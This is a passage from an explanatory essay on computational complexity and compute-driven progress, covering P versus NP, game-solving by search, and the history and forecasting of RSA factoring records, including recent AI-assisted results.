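For some problem families, mathematicians have proved that no method can avoid taking exponential time. Aviezri Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein proved this in 1981 for deciding which player can force a win from a given chess position on an n-by-n board. J. M. Robson soon did the same for checkers and for Go under Japanese rules. Any computation that runs for an exponentially long time can be encoded as a position on a large enough board, so a fast method for the game would give a fast way to do all those computations, which theorists have proved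 impossible. These proofs are about how the required time grows with the size of the board, and they don't show how hard the game is on the ordinary board.

Most problems of practical interest have no such proof. Fortnow's group of friends, the shortest round trip and tens of thousands of other problems belong to a class called NP, in which a computer can check a proposed answer quickly. (For the round trip, the question has to be whether a route shorter than a given length exists.) A fast method for any one of these problems would give a fast method for every problem in NP. NP would then equal P, the class of problems that a computer can solve in a time that grows only as a fixed power of the input's length. Nearly all experts believe that P and NP differ, but nobody has proved it.

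Whether P equals NP was still an open question as of 3 December 2026. Fortnow wrote that day that it was the biggest open problem in mathematics now that the Riemann hypothesis has a proof, and that he did not expect "man or machine" to settle it in his lifetime. Scott Aaronson, another complexity theorist, is more hopeful. According to Root.cz, he wrote after November's AI results that he felt for the first time that a proof that P differs from NP might not be far off.

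Proving that P equals NP, or that it doesn't, might change little for a forecaster. Fortnow points out that P could equal NP through an algorithm too slow to use. Even if P differs from NP, SAT solvers and neural networks could still work well on the problems people care about.

In October 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each announced that an AI model had disproved a separate assumption, the exponential time hypothesis. It concerns 3-SAT, which asks whether n on–off switches can satisfy a list of conditions that each involve at most three switches. Trying every setting takes about 2^n steps, and the best methods before 2026 took about 1.3^n. In 1999 the computer scientists Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed that the exponent must always grow in proportion to n, and hundreds of later studies relied on this hypothesis. Ryan Williams of MIT, who had long doubted it, felt vindicated,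 while Impagliazzo expected "no immediate consequences for almost all people", according to The Standard's *Shock, vindication, regret*.

The new running time supports Impagliazzo's expectation. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) gives it as 2 to the power O(n log log n/√log n). The fraction log log n/√log n shrinks so slowly that even with 2^100 switches and the hidden constant set to one, the exponent is still about two-thirds of n.

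With realistic constants, the new method is useless in practice. Majdoddin (2026), in *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm*, improved Anthropic's algorithm and estimated that it would beat the best older methods only for problems with more than about 2^8,600,000,000 switches. For an easier type of problem, with as many conditions as switches, the improved version wins from about 2^420 conditions. An Earth-sized computer at Bremermann's limit could not read that many conditions in ten billion years. Better tuning won't make the approach practical, since Majdoddin also proved that, under his cost model, no algorithm built on the same kind of grid could gain anything on general 3-SAT below about 2^6,000 switches.

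An older and weaker assumption, the Satisfiability Hypothesis of 1990, remains plausible. Brunner and colleagues recommend returning to it, and show that it is equivalent to the claim that no method solves 3-SAT in 2^(n^c) steps for any fixed c below 1, such as 0.99. They also show that many earlier conclusions about how many steps other problems require still follow from it in a very slightly weaker form. If the hypothesis is true, each doubling of computing power will keep adding very little to the size of the hardest 3-SAT problems that anyone can solve.

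On 23 November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI independently published proofs of a conjecture about the permanent that Leslie Valiant made in 1979. The conjecture concerns arithmetic circuits, which are sequences of additions and multiplications. VP is, roughly, the class of formulas that such circuits can compute in a number of steps that grows only as a fixed power of the problem's size. VNP is a broader class that includes the permanent. The proofs show that VP differs from VNP, so no method for the permanent that uses only additions and multiplications can scale as well as elimination does for the determinant. Both companies also published versions of their proofs that a computer can check.

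This result doesn't settle P versus NP. Eurasia Review illustrates the difference with the Swedish map. In its example, each road has a different symbol, and the formula multiplies the symbols along each possible tour and adds up the products for all the tours. The new theorem covers this kind of formula, but someone who only wants to know whether one short tour exists doesn't need to compute it. Separating VP from VNP also doesn't by itself prove that computing the permanent takes exponentially many operations, because the number could grow like n^(log n), which outgrows every fixed power of n but still falls far short of 2^n.

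### Steady gains from exponential growth

Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, measured what people have gained in practice from faster computers, which theorems about worst cases do not show. They gathered records of how well systems performed in chess, Go, weather prediction, protein folding and oil exploration, and how much computing power those systems used. They then estimated how performance changed with each tenfold increase in computing power, and how much of the variation in performance computing power could explain.

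The share ranged from 49% to 94%. In most of the fields, growth in computing power mattered at least as much as everything else together. But each further improvement of the same size required multiplying the computation by the same factor. The last column of the table gives the results as gains per doubling.

| Field | Measure | Gain from 10 times the computation | Gain per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
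| Chess | Elo rating | 242 points | 73 points |
| Go | Elo rating | 246 points | 74 points |
| Weather | Accuracy of forecasts three days ahead | one-third of a degree | 0.1 degree |
| Protein folding | Match with the real structure, from 0 to 100 | 6.7 points | 2 points |
| Oil exploration (BP) | Share of wells that succeed | 43 percentage points | 13 percentage points |

As long as computing power grows exponentially, progress in these fields looks steady. If computing power stops getting cheaper, the same progress requires exponentially growing budgets, which Thompson and colleagues expect few users to accept.

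Because the easier wells were running out, BP's success rate would have fallen by 14 percentage points a year if the company had kept using the same amount of computing. To keep the rate constant, BP would have had to multiply its computing power by about 2.1 every year, slightly more than a yearly doubling.

Weather prediction shows why each gain requires so much more computing power. A physical model divides the atmosphere into cells and calculates how conditions in each one change over time. Halving the spacing in all three dimensions creates eight times as many cells and requires time steps half as long, so the work grows 16-fold, or by four doublings. Small errors in the initial measurements also grow rapidly as the forecast extends further ahead. Faster computers, better observations and better models have together extended the range of useful forecasts by about one day per decade.

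The percentages credited to computing power probably overstate its separate contribution. Computers and algorithms improved during the same decades, so some of the gains from better algorithms can show up in the statistics as gains from computing power. In chess, Thompson and colleagues found that computing power explained 88% of the variation in performance, whereas Grace attributed only about half of the progress to hardware.

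The contrast between linear and exponential growth also depends on the scale of measurement. In the Elo system, a lead of 400 points corresponds to odds of ten to one. Tenfold growth in computing power adds 242 points in chess, which multiplies a player's odds by about four. That is much less discouraging than a fixed number of rating points. No such conversion applies to degrees of temperature or successful oil wells.

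### Chess

A chess program looks ahead through possible moves and replies, then estimates who is winning in the positions it reaches. A typical position has about 35 legal moves, so a program that examines every possibility needs about 35 times as much computation, or just over five doublings, to look one ply (a move by one player) further.

Alpha–beta search greatly reduces this work. Once the program finds a reply that makes a move worse than one it has already examined, it stops looking at other replies to that move. If it examines moves in an ideal order, it searches only about the square root of the full number of positions, so each extra ply takes about six times as much computing, or 2.6 doublings. A thousandfold increase in computing power lets the program look almost four plies further ahead, instead of two without alpha–beta. Modern programs skip far more moves, at some risk of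 missing a good one, so an extra ply takes them much less computing.

Deeper search fairly reliably improves play. In the early 1980s Ken Thompson had versions of his chess computer Belle that searched to different depths play one another. Each extra ply added roughly 200 rating points. This fits the figure of 73 points per doubling, since the 2.6 doublings needed for an extra ply would add about 190 points. If one of two equally strong programs gets twice the computing power, it can expect to score about 60% against the other instead of 50%.

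Thompson and colleagues followed chess programs from Alex Bernstein's in 1957 to Komodo 13.1 in 2019. Over that period, ratings rose by 37.6 points a year, and the computing power the programs used grew 100-millionfold. Computing power grew by an average of 38% a year, doubling about every two years and two months. At 242 points per tenfold increase, this growth accounts for about 34 of the 37.6 points gained each year.

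IBM's engineers used this kind of relationship to plan Deep Blue. They expected each tenfold increase in speed to add about 200 rating points, and worked out how much hardware they needed to beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. In February 1996 Deep Blue won a game against him but lost the match. In May 1997 it won the rematch by 3½ points to 2½, using 480 specialised processors to examine up to 200 million positions a second. It was roughly twice as fast as in 1996, but by the team's rule the extra speed alone would have added only about 60 rating points. The engineers had also redesigned the chips to judge positions better, with help from grandmasters.

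In the Belle experiments, the last extra plies of search added fewer points than the first. Ernst Heinz found the same pattern around 2000 when he had the program Fritz play thousands of games against versions of itself that searched one ply less. The gains must eventually shrink because no program can do better than perfect play. As two strong programs approach it, more of their games end in draws, and the one that searches deeper has fewer mistakes to exploit. The trend measured by Thompson and colleagues can stay straighter because it compares programs of different generations, whose methods also improved.

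Thompson and colleagues cite a study which found that a modern chess program would have reached Kasparov's level on a 100-megahertz 486 personal computer from 1994, three years before his rematch with Deep Blue. Old programs also become much stronger on modern machines. Either better software or faster hardware could therefore bring a program to that level, but Deep Blue's builders had to rely on hardware because nobody had yet written the better program.

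Beating people at chess is also much easier than playing perfectly. In July 2021 the best program, Stockfish, was rated 665 points above the highest rating any human has achieved. But nobody has established whether White can force a win from the starting position.

### Games and proofs settled by search

Checkers, a simpler game than chess played on the same board, has been solved. In 2007 Jonathan Schaeffer and colleagues at the University of Alberta announced that the game ends in a draw if neither player makes a mistake. Checkers has about 5 × 10^20 possible positions. The team worked backwards from the end of the game and recorded the result of every position with ten or fewer pieces, about 39 trillion positions. They then searched forwards from the opening until every line of play needed for the proof reached one of those positions.

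The proof needed about 10^14 calculations, far fewer than the number of positions, because it didn't have to consider every move by both players. To show that White can secure a draw, for example, the program needs only one good reply to each of Black's moves. Dozens of computers worked on the problem for much of the time from 1989 onwards. The team stopped extending its tables of endgames in the 1990s and resumed in 2001 with much faster machines, which is roughly consistent with the rule about waiting.

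In 2023, Hiroki Takizawa of the Japanese company Preferred Networks announced that Othello, like checkers, ends in a draw with perfect play. Othello has about 10^28 possible positions, 20 million times as many as checkers. Takizawa adapted a strong existing program, Edax, to search the necessary lines of play on a cluster of computers. The search required no new theory of the game, so this is one of the best examples of cheaper computing making a known approach practical.

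Solving chess looks far off by the same arithmetic. Chess has about 5 × 10^44 possible positions. If solving it required examining the same fraction of positions as in checkers, it would take about 10^24 times as much work, or 80 doublings. At one doubling a year from 2007, computers would finish in 2087, and at one every 1.7 years they would finish in 2143. But the fraction is a guess, and better ways to skip irrelevant moves could eliminate the need for dozens of those doublings.

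Mathematicians have also used search to settle questions in pure mathematics. One was whether each whole number can be coloured red or blue so that no three numbers with a² + b² = c², such as 3, 4 and 5, all have the same colour. In 2016 Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek proved that this is possible for the numbers up to 7,824 but not up to 7,825. Their proof, the 200-terabyte one that Vice reported, was then the largest ever produced.

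There are 2^7,825 ways to colour those numbers, far too many for any computer to check one by one. The mathematicians used symmetry and other shortcuts to reduce these to fewer than a trillion cases. They then split the problem into about a million parts that a SAT solver could handle independently. The search took about two days on 800 processor cores of a supercomputer.

The next problem in a family can be much harder than the last, as a related colouring problem shows. The task is to find how far someone can colour the numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on before some a, b and a + b must share a colour. With four colours, the answer is 44, which mathematicians found by computer in the 1960s. With five, it is 160, but proving this took about another half-century of progress in hardware and solvers. Heule did it in 2017, using about 14 processor-years and producing a proof of two petabytes.

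### Where a new method came first

The strategy that worked for Deep Blue faced two obstacles in Go. The first was the number of possible moves. After each player has moved once, chess has 400 possible positions and Go has about 130,000. The second was that nobody could write a fast rule for judging who was ahead, as programmers had done for chess by counting pieces and other features. In 1997 the astrophysicist Piet Hut told the *New York Times* that computers might need a hundred years or longer to beat humans at Go.

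DeepMind's AlphaGo defeated Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, in 2016, only 19 years after Hut's forecast. It used roughly 7,500 times as much computing power as Deep Blue, according to Thompson and colleagues, or about 13 doublings at a rate of one every year and a half. A simple calculation suggests that 13 doublings would not have been enough for Deep Blue's approach to succeed at Go. Go has about 250 legal moves in a typical position, so an alpha–beta search to Deep Blue's usual depth of about 12 plies would take roughly 130,000 times as much work as in chess, or 17 doublings. Even then, the program would have lacked a reliable way to evaluate the positions it reached.

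AlphaGo learned to judge positions by training on human games and games against itself. One neural network suggested moves, another estimated the chance of winning, and a search used both to concentrate on the most promising lines of play. In an earlier match against the European champion, Fan Hui, AlphaGo examined thousands of times fewer positions than Deep Blue had against Kasparov. Growth in computing power contributed to the victory by making AlphaGo's training possible, but a forecast based on conventional search would have predicted a much later date.

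Protein structure prediction followed a similar course, but the two methods differed more clearly. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and biologists want to predict that shape from the amino acid sequence. The direct approach is to simulate how the forces between atoms move the chain. In 1999 IBM announced Blue Gene, a $100 million project to build a computer powerful enough to study folding this way.

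A protein-folding simulation has to advance in steps of about two femtoseconds, or two millionths of a billionth of a second, so one millisecond of folding takes about 500 billion steps in sequence. D. E. Shaw Research built a special-purpose supercomputer, Anton, and by 2011 had simulated the folding of 12 small, fast-folding proteins of up to 80 amino acids. Many proteins are several times longer and take seconds or more to fold. Simulating a folding time a thousand times longer in the same computing time takes ten doublings in the speed of each step, and a larger molecule also adds work to each step.

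In 2020 DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicted most of the protein structures in an international test about as accurately as laboratory experiments could. It used patterns learned from about 170,000 known structures and from the sequences of related proteins, rather than simulating how each protein folds. Amino acids that touch each other tend to change together during evolution, so the sequences contain clues to the structure. Training took a few weeks on 128 processor cores of Google's AI chips, a modest amount of computation even then.

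For proteins unlike any with a known structure, the best median score in the test rose from about 60 points in 2018 to 87 in 2020. At the rate Thompson and colleagues measured, 6.7 points per tenfold increase in computing power, a 27-point gain would have required about 10,000 times as much computing power, or 13 doublings in two years. The earlier trend did not predict what a new method, AlphaFold, could do. AlphaFold also depended on decades of laboratory work to determine the structures it learned from, work that no estimate of computing power would have included.

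AlphaFold predicts a protein's final shape but not how the chain folds into it. Researchers who want to simulate the folding atom by atom still need faster computers.

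## Factoring large numbers: forecasts and records since 1977

Factoring has a longer and better documented record of forecasts than chess or protein folding. Factoring breaks RSA, which Rivest, Shamir and Leonard Adleman invented in 1977. People who choose key lengths therefore have to predict, often decades ahead, how much computing power an attacker will have.

In 1991 the inventors' company, RSA Security, published a list of such numbers and offered cash prizes for their factors. Each number is fixed and public, and the people who factor one usually report how much computation they used. Anyone can check an answer with a single division, as Scientific American's *Was this record-setting encryption crack a fluke—or the new normal?* points out. Researchers use the results to recommend key lengths, according to *New record set for cryptographic challenge* (2020).

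The names of RSA numbers can be misleading, according to *New RSA number factored*, because some give the length in decimal digits and others in bits. RSA-260 has 260 decimal digits, but RSA-768 is smaller, with 768 bits and only 232 digits. Numbers with a special pattern, which RSA numbers lack, are much easier to factor. LORIA's *Integer Factoring Records* lists one of 320 digits, 2^1061 − 1, that volunteers factored in 2012.

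### How the sieves work

The methods behind the records search for two different squares that leave the same remainder when divided by N, the number to be factored. Dividing N by every possible prime would take far too long for numbers of this size.

When N is 1,649, the square of 41 is 1,681, which leaves a remainder of 32 on division by N, and the square of 43 is 1,849, which leaves 200. Neither remainder is a square, but their product is 6,400, or 80². The product of 41 and 43 is 1,763, which leaves 114. So 114² and 80² leave the same remainder. The difference between 114 and 80 is 34, which shares the factor 17 with 1,649, and dividing 1,649 by 17 gives the other factor, 97. Some pairs of squares give only the trivial factors 1 and N, in which case the program tries another pair.

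For a large N, the program first collects millions or billions of relations, which are numbers like 41 and 43 whose remainders split entirely into small primes. It finds them by sieving, or marking the multiples of each small prime across a long range. Machines can sieve different ranges without communicating. Then, in the matrix step, the program solves a huge system of equations to choose a set of relations in which every prime appears an even number of times, so that the product is a square. The usual methods repeatedly multiply a vector by the same matrix, and each multiplication depends on the result of the previous one.

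The quadratic sieve, which Carl Pomerance devised in the early 1980s, works this way. The number field sieve, which dates from around 1990, uses more elaborate arithmetic so that the numbers that must split into small primes are much smaller. It also begins with a search for suitable polynomials, which machines can easily share. The approximate number of steps for each method is:

quadratic sieve: exp((ln N)^(1/2) × (ln ln N)^(1/2))

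number field sieve: exp(1.923 × (ln N)^(1/3) × (ln ln N)^(2/3))

The constant 1.923 is the cube root of 64/9. Both formulas leave out correction terms, so they are better for comparing the computation needed to factor two numbers of similar size than for estimating the computation needed for either. In practice, the quadratic sieve is faster for numbers up to about 100 to 110 digits, according to *CUDA-MPQS* (Januszewski and Heinrichs, 2026).

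### Forecasts and outcomes

Martin Gardner introduced RSA to readers of *Scientific American* in August 1977 and printed a 129-digit number for them to factor. He reported Rivest's estimate that factoring a 125-digit number would take about 40 quadrillion years. In April 1994, a team with about 600 volunteers factored Gardner's number, now called RSA-129, after eight months using the quadratic sieve.

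Slow hardware explains very little of the error. When the inventors published RSA in 1978, they gave a formula for the number of operations needed by the best factoring method they knew. The formula has the same form as the one for the quadratic sieve above. For RSA-129, it gives about 19,000 years at a million operations a second. The 1994 team used about 5,000 years of computing at a million instructions a second. The close agreement is partly luck, because an operation and an instruction are not quite the same thing. But the figure of 40 quadrillion years was about two trillion times too high by the inventors' own formula.

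Later forecasters estimated the required computing more accurately but made a different mistake. In *The Future of Integer Factorization* (1995), the mathematician Andrew Odlyzko assumed that an open project could borrow 0.1% of the world's computing power for a year. His figures implied that such a project could factor a 768-bit number by 2004 and probably a 1,024-bit number by 2014. A team did not factor RSA-768 until December 2009, and nobody had announced the factors of a general 1,024-bit RSA number by early December 2026.

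Richard Brent fitted a line to past records in *Recent Progress and Prospects for Integer Factorisation Algorithms* (2000). The exponent in the number field sieve's formula depends mainly on the cube root of the number's length. If computing power grows exponentially, the cube root of the record length should therefore rise in a nearly straight line. For a number of D digits, Brent's line gives the year as:

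year = 13.24 × D^(1/3) + 1928.6

| Number | Year on Brent's line | Actual date |
|---|---|---|
| RSA-768 (232 digits) | 2010 | December 2009 |
| RSA-250 | 2012 | February 2020 |
| RSA-260 | 2013 | September 2026 |
| RSA-896 (270 digits) | 2014 | September 2026 |
| 1,024 bits (309 digits) | 2018 | not yet |
| 2,048 bits (617 digits) | 2041 | not yet |

Brent's line was almost exactly right for ten years and then failed, in large part because it had in effect assumed that spending would keep growing. In 1999 the sieving for RSA-155, a 512-bit number, took about 36 years of processor time, while RSA-768 took about 2,000 core-years ten years later. By the formula, RSA-768 needed about 6,100 times as much work, or 12.6 doublings. The larger effort accounted for nearly six of these, and better hardware and software accounted for the rest, about one every year and a half. After 2009 the effort grew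 little, and RSA-250 took 2,700 core-years, only a third more than RSA-768.

The RSA-768 team made a similar mistake. They estimated that a 1,024-bit number would be about a thousand times harder to factor, and expected academics to do it well within a decade, though not within five years. For that to happen, computing power had to double at least every year. But each core did only about 4.4 times as much useful work in 2020 as in 2009, though the same money also bought more cores.

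In *Selecting Cryptographic Key Sizes* (2001), Lenstra and Verheul combined their growth rates for hardware, budgets and factoring algorithms into a formula that multiplies an attacker's effective computing power by 2^(1/1.5 + 1/10 + 1/1.5), or 2.7, each year. They took 1982 as the last year in which DES was adequately secure and extrapolated from the attack it could have withstood then. They used the running-time formula for the number field sieve to convert the result into a key length. By this estimate, 1,024-bit keys were adequate until about 2002 and 2,048-bit keys until about 2022.

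These dates include a deliberate safety margin, so it would be unfair to treat them as predictions of public records, but the growth rate can be tested. RSA-896 needs about 250,000 times as much work as RSA-155, or 17.9 doublings. At Lenstra and Verheul's rate of one doubling every 8.4 months, that takes 12.5 years, which would have put RSA-896 within reach of a similar effort in early 2012. It took 27 years, an average of 18 months per doubling. Their most doubtful assumption was that better algorithms would keep halving the work every 18 months, which would have meant a further 260,000-fold reduction in work over those 27 years. Record-setters improved their programs but used the number field sieve throughout. Overestimating the growth rate does little harm to someone choosing a key length.

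### Two records in sixteen days

The table gives the main records set with the number field sieve. Its last column uses the cost formula, with RSA-896 set to one.

| Number | Bits | Date | Computation reported | Relative work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RSA-155 | 512 | August 1999 | 36 processor-years (sieving) | 1/250,000 |
| RSA-768 | 768 | December 2009 | about 2,000 core-years | 1/40 |
| RSA-250 | 829 | February 2020 | 2,700 core-years | 1/7 |
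| RSA-260 | 862 | September 2026 | 4,900 GPU-days (13.4 GPU-years) | 1/2.6 |
| RSA-896 | 896 | September 2026 | about 30 GPU-years | 1 |

For RSA-250, sieving took 2,450 core-years and the matrix step took 250, according to Schneier on Security's *RSA-250 Factored* (2020). The computation used tens of thousands of machines and took a few months.

More than six years passed before the next record. Emmanuel Thomé, a member of the RSA-250 team, expected RSA-260 to need about three times as much computation. At one doubling every 1.7 years, computing power triples in under three years, so RSA-260 was probably feasible for a similar budget by about the end of 2022. The long delay suggests that nobody had made a serious enough attempt. A record can therefore come years after the computation became affordable.

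Eric Lu, an engineer at the AI company Cognition, factored RSA-260 on 3 September 2026. According to Root.cz, choosing the polynomial took 643 GPU-days, sieving took 3,813 and the matrix took 467. Lu valued the total GPU time at about $414,000, although he used spare capacity. The main computation took about two weeks. It produced 13.85 billion relations, of which 8.3 billion were distinct, and a matrix with 656 million rows.

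Lu used an existing algorithm. With help from Devin, Cognition's AI programming agent, he adapted CADO-NFS, the free program that the RSA-250 team had used, to run its most demanding parts on GPUs. He estimated that this made sieving about ten times cheaper than with the best publicly known methods. Measured against RSA-250, the cost halved about every two years.

In 2014, *Cofactorization on Graphics Processing Units* described how to move one part of the search for relations to a GPU, while ordinary processors still did the sieving because it needs so much memory. Cheaper GPU arithmetic lowered the price of factoring only after someone rewrote the rest of the program. A forecast based on GPU prices would therefore have been too optimistic for years, and one based on past factoring costs would have missed the sudden drop in 2026.

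Stephen Weis, a researcher at Anthropic, broke Lu's record by factoring RSA-896, 16 days after Lu found his factors. In *RSA-896* (2026), Weis reports that he factored it with the AI model Claude on 19 September. The computation used up to 2,048 GPUs and about 30 GPU-years over ten days, according to Januszewski and Heinrichs. Ivezic's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (2026) reports that the GPUs would otherwise have been idle. Newsroom America's *Rumors of AI Factoring Breakthrough Stir Encryption Fears* (2026) attributes the result to coordinating computing capacity rather than to a new algorithm.

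The formula predicts that RSA-896 needs 2.6 times as much work as RSA-260, and the reported GPU time was 2.2 times as long. Closer agreement could hardly be expected, since the two projects may have used different chips and programs.

Factoring RSA-155 in 1999 and RSA-896 in 2026 also took similar amounts of machine time, 36 processor-years and 30 GPU-years. If a modern AI chip costs between five and ten times as much as a workstation did in 1999, the work a fixed budget buys has doubled every 1.7 to 1.9 years. This is close to the 1.7 years that Epoch AI measured for AI chips, and much slower than a yearly doubling.

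A small experiment gives a similar rate. Matthew McPherrin factored a 512-bit key from a 1999 web browser in 32 hours on one desktop processor, according to Root.cz's *Starý 512bitový RSA kľúč z Netscape 4.51 padol za 32 hodín* ("An old 512-bit RSA key from Netscape 4.51 fell in 32 hours"). Sieving alone for RSA-155, a number of the same length, had taken nearly 10,000 times as many processor-hours. That is 13.3 doublings in 27 years, or one every two years. Counting only to 2020, when the processor went on sale, gives one every 1.6 years.

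### An old method on new chips

In July 2026, Januszewski and Heinrichs factored RSA-155 again, this time with the quadratic sieve. Nobody had used the quadratic sieve for a number that large, because the number field sieve has been the better choice for records since 1996. The experiment is close to a pure test of the brute-force forecast because it applied an old method to a previously factored number on much faster machines.

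In 1994, a forecaster could have estimated when RSA-155 would be factored. By the quadratic sieve's running-time formula, it needs about 108 times as much work as RSA-129, or 6.8 doublings of computing power. At 1.7 years per doubling, an effort like the volunteers' could have factored it by the end of 2005. Another team factored it in 1999 by using the number field sieve instead. The forecast was correct only as a date by which the quadratic sieve would probably be sufficient.

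By 2026 the old method needed 700.6 GPU-hours, which would cost about $1,650 at the March rental price of $2.35 an hour for an H100. RSA-130, which is one digit longer than RSA-129, took less than 26 GPU-hours on an older chip, the A100, compared with the eight months volunteers needed to factor RSA-129 in 1994.

The quadratic sieve's own records moved slowly in between:

- RSA-129 in 1994, with about 600 volunteers
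- a 135-digit number in 2002
- RSA-140 in June 2020, with about 6,000 core-hours
- RSA-150 in June 2025, with 11,664 core-hours
- RSA-155 in July 2026, with 700.6 GPU-hours

Hobbyists set the records of 2020 and 2025. Nobody with a large budget had any reason to use an inferior method, so better hardware mostly made the computation cheaper rather than the factored numbers larger.

Getting the old method to run on new chips and handle larger numbers also took a good deal of programming. Sieving is awkward for a GPU because it makes scattered changes to a large area of memory. Januszewski and Heinrichs used AI coding tools to write the finished program, which has about 70,000 lines. An early version worked for RSA-140 but failed for the larger RSA-155, because a counter that could hold values only up to 255 overflowed. The program then discarded an estimated 98% to 99.5% of the most useful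 relations without warning.

The timings are a good example of Amdahl's law. Sixty-four H100 chips did the sieving in 10.8 hours, then a single chip took 10.9 hours to solve the matrix and find the factors. The second stage used 1.6% of the GPU time but took half the running time. Using more chips for sieving could at most have halved the total running time.

Switching to the better algorithm still speeds up factoring far more than a new chip does. Januszewski and Heinrichs cite work by Lu in which a number field sieve calculation for a number of the same length took about 1.2 GPU-days, roughly 1/24 of the time theirs took, although part of the difference comes from newer GPUs. The advantage grows with the size of the number. Extending the comparison to 1,024 bits, using the formulas for how much computation each algorithm needs, gives a saving of about 20,000-fold, or 14 doublings of computing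 power.

### The forecast for 1,024 and 2,048 bits

RSA-896 is the best starting point for a forecast because it is the largest and most recent record. The exponent in the number field sieve's formula is 56.7 for RSA-896, 60.1 for a 1,024-bit number and 81.0 for a 2,048-bit number. The gap factor is e raised to the difference between the larger number's exponent and RSA-896's, which gives about 30 for 1,024 bits and 3.5 × 10^10 for 2,048 bits. The table shows when the same budget, which buys about 30 GPU-years at today's prices, would be enough.

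| Key length | Gap factor F | Doublings | D = 1 year | D = 1.7 years | D = 2.3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 bits | 30 | 4.9 | 2031 | 2035 | 2038 |
| 2,048 bits | 3.5 × 10^10 | 35 | 2061 | 2086 | 2107 |

The 1.7-year column fits the history of factoring best. The forecast for 1,024 bits is much more reliable than the one for 2,048 bits, because an error in D moves the first date by a few years and the second by decades. No trend in computing has continued unchanged for 60 years, and the physical limits on chips could easily disrupt this one.

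Two independent estimates support the gap factors. *Des chercheurs publient une nouvelle méthode pour casser les signatures RSA* ("Researchers publish a new method for breaking RSA signatures") estimates that factoring a 1,024-bit key would take 500,000 to a million core-years. Starting from the 2,700 core-years for RSA-250, the formula gives about 550,000. Cryptographers usually equate 1,024-bit RSA with 2^80 operations and 2,048-bit RSA with 2^112, according to Tom's Hardware's *Novel attack slashes computing power needed to crack textbook RSA cryptography*. The difference is 32 doublings, and the formula gives 30.

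Governments and large AI companies can already afford to factor a 1,024-bit number. At the price Lu used, RSA-896 would have cost about $930,000, so a 1,024-bit number would cost about $28 million. It would take roughly 900 GPU-years, or 11,000 GPUs for a month. The dates in the table are for attackers who can spend only about a million dollars.

The 2008 blog post's forecast of about $10,000 for a 1,024-bit key was therefore wrong by a factor of nearly 3,000, even with eight extra years of progress. The error arose partly because the post assumed that computing power would double every year.

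Factoring a 2,048-bit number at today's prices would cost about $33 quadrillion, hundreds of times the world's annual output. If computing power doubles every 1.7 years, an attacker with close to a billion dollars, a thousand times Weis's budget, would need ten fewer doublings but would still have to wait until about 2069.

The matrix step could cause further delay. In theory, the number of rows grows with the square root of the total work. That rule predicts 3.9-fold growth from RSA-768 to RSA-260, and the actual growth was 3.4-fold, from 193 million to 656 million rows. By the same rule, a 1,024-bit number would need about six billion rows, which a cluster of GPUs could hold in memory. A 2,048-bit number would need about 2 × 10^14. With the settings that Januszewski and Heinrichs used, the solver would then have to carry out about 1.5 trillion multiplications in sequence. To finish in a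 year, it would have to do each one in about 20 microseconds, with the matrix spread over more than a million chips. Different settings could shorten the sequence, but a forecast based only on total operations doesn't account for the time these sequential steps take.

### What could upset the forecast

A large quantum computer would make the table for 2,048 bits irrelevant. In 1994 Peter Shor published a quantum factoring method whose number of steps grows only as a fixed power of the length of the number being factored. In *Google research shows quantum computers could break RSA encryption sooner than expected*, Jacobs describes a 2025 estimate by Craig Gidney of Google that a machine with fewer than a million imperfect qubits (the quantum equivalent of bits) could factor a 2,048-bit number in less than a week. A 2019 estimate had put the requirement at 20 million qubits.

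Better quantum algorithms and error correction reduced the necessary hardware 20-fold in six years, before anyone had built the machine. One of the largest quantum processors in 2025 had 1,121 qubits, about 1/900 of the number needed. IBM aimed to build a 100,000-qubit computer by 2033. Breaking a 2,048-bit key would also require very low error rates and about five days of uninterrupted operation. Even so, quantum computers seem much more likely than cheaper GPUs to break such keys before the middle of the century.

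An attacker may also be able to avoid factoring. In 2026 researchers from the University of California San Diego and the French institute Inria forged signatures for a 1,024-bit RSA key after 1,380 core-years of preparation, about 400 times less than the formula gives for factoring the key. Each further forgery took 180 core-years. The attack requires billions of answers from a device that holds the secret key and applies RSA without the usual safeguards. Under those conditions, it reduces the work from 2^80 to 2^65 operations for 1,024-bit keys and from 2^112 to 2^90 for 2,048-bit keys, according to Tom's Hardware. These reductions equal 15 and 22 doublings of computing power, but the remaining work for 2,048-bit keys is still far out of reach.

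AI agents at Google DeepMind then produced a version that took 3.5 times less processor time, the Russian technology site iXBT reported in November. The agents also found a way to factor many keys of the same length together, which reduces the computation for each additional 1,024-bit key about 30-fold compared with earlier techniques. For an attacker with many targets, that is equivalent to nearly five doublings of computing power, but it does not help someone who wants to factor only one key.

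A better general algorithm would have the most sudden effect. Researchers have set the records with the number field sieve for three decades, but this is weak evidence that no improvement exists. The attack on HAWK, a much younger system, showed how weak such evidence can be.

### Google's proof and the rumours that followed

On 25 November 2026 Google published a proof about factoring by Cogentic, a system of AI agents based on Gemini 4. The result improves a guarantee on expected running time that had stood since 1992 (Exame, 2026). Experience supports the formula for the number field sieve's running time, but the formula depends on unproved assumptions about how often the numbers in the sieve split into small primes. The best proved bound before Cogentic's, by Hendrik Lenstra and Pomerance, had the same form as the quadratic sieve's formula.

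Cogentic proved a bound with the same powers of ln N and ln ln N as the number field sieve's formula, but with a constant of 105 instead of 1.923 multiplying the exponent. If the smaller terms in both are ignored, the new bound for a 2,048-bit number is about 10^1,921 steps, and the 1992 bound is about 10^44. Even dividing by every candidate up to the square root of the number would take only about 10^308 steps. The new bound is lower than the 1992 bound only for numbers longer than about 60 trillion bits.

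The algorithm may run much faster than guaranteed, but Google did not present evidence that it beats existing methods on numbers of practical size. The computing requirements in the forecast come from actual runs of the number field sieve, and the proof does not change them.

Another proof from November, in *Improved deterministic integer factorization by quadratic-image sieving* (2026), slightly improves the bound on the number of steps for methods that make no random choices. The bound still grows roughly as N^(1/5), where N is the number being factored. For a 2,048-bit number, that is about 10^123 steps, compared with about 10^35 by the number field sieve's formula.

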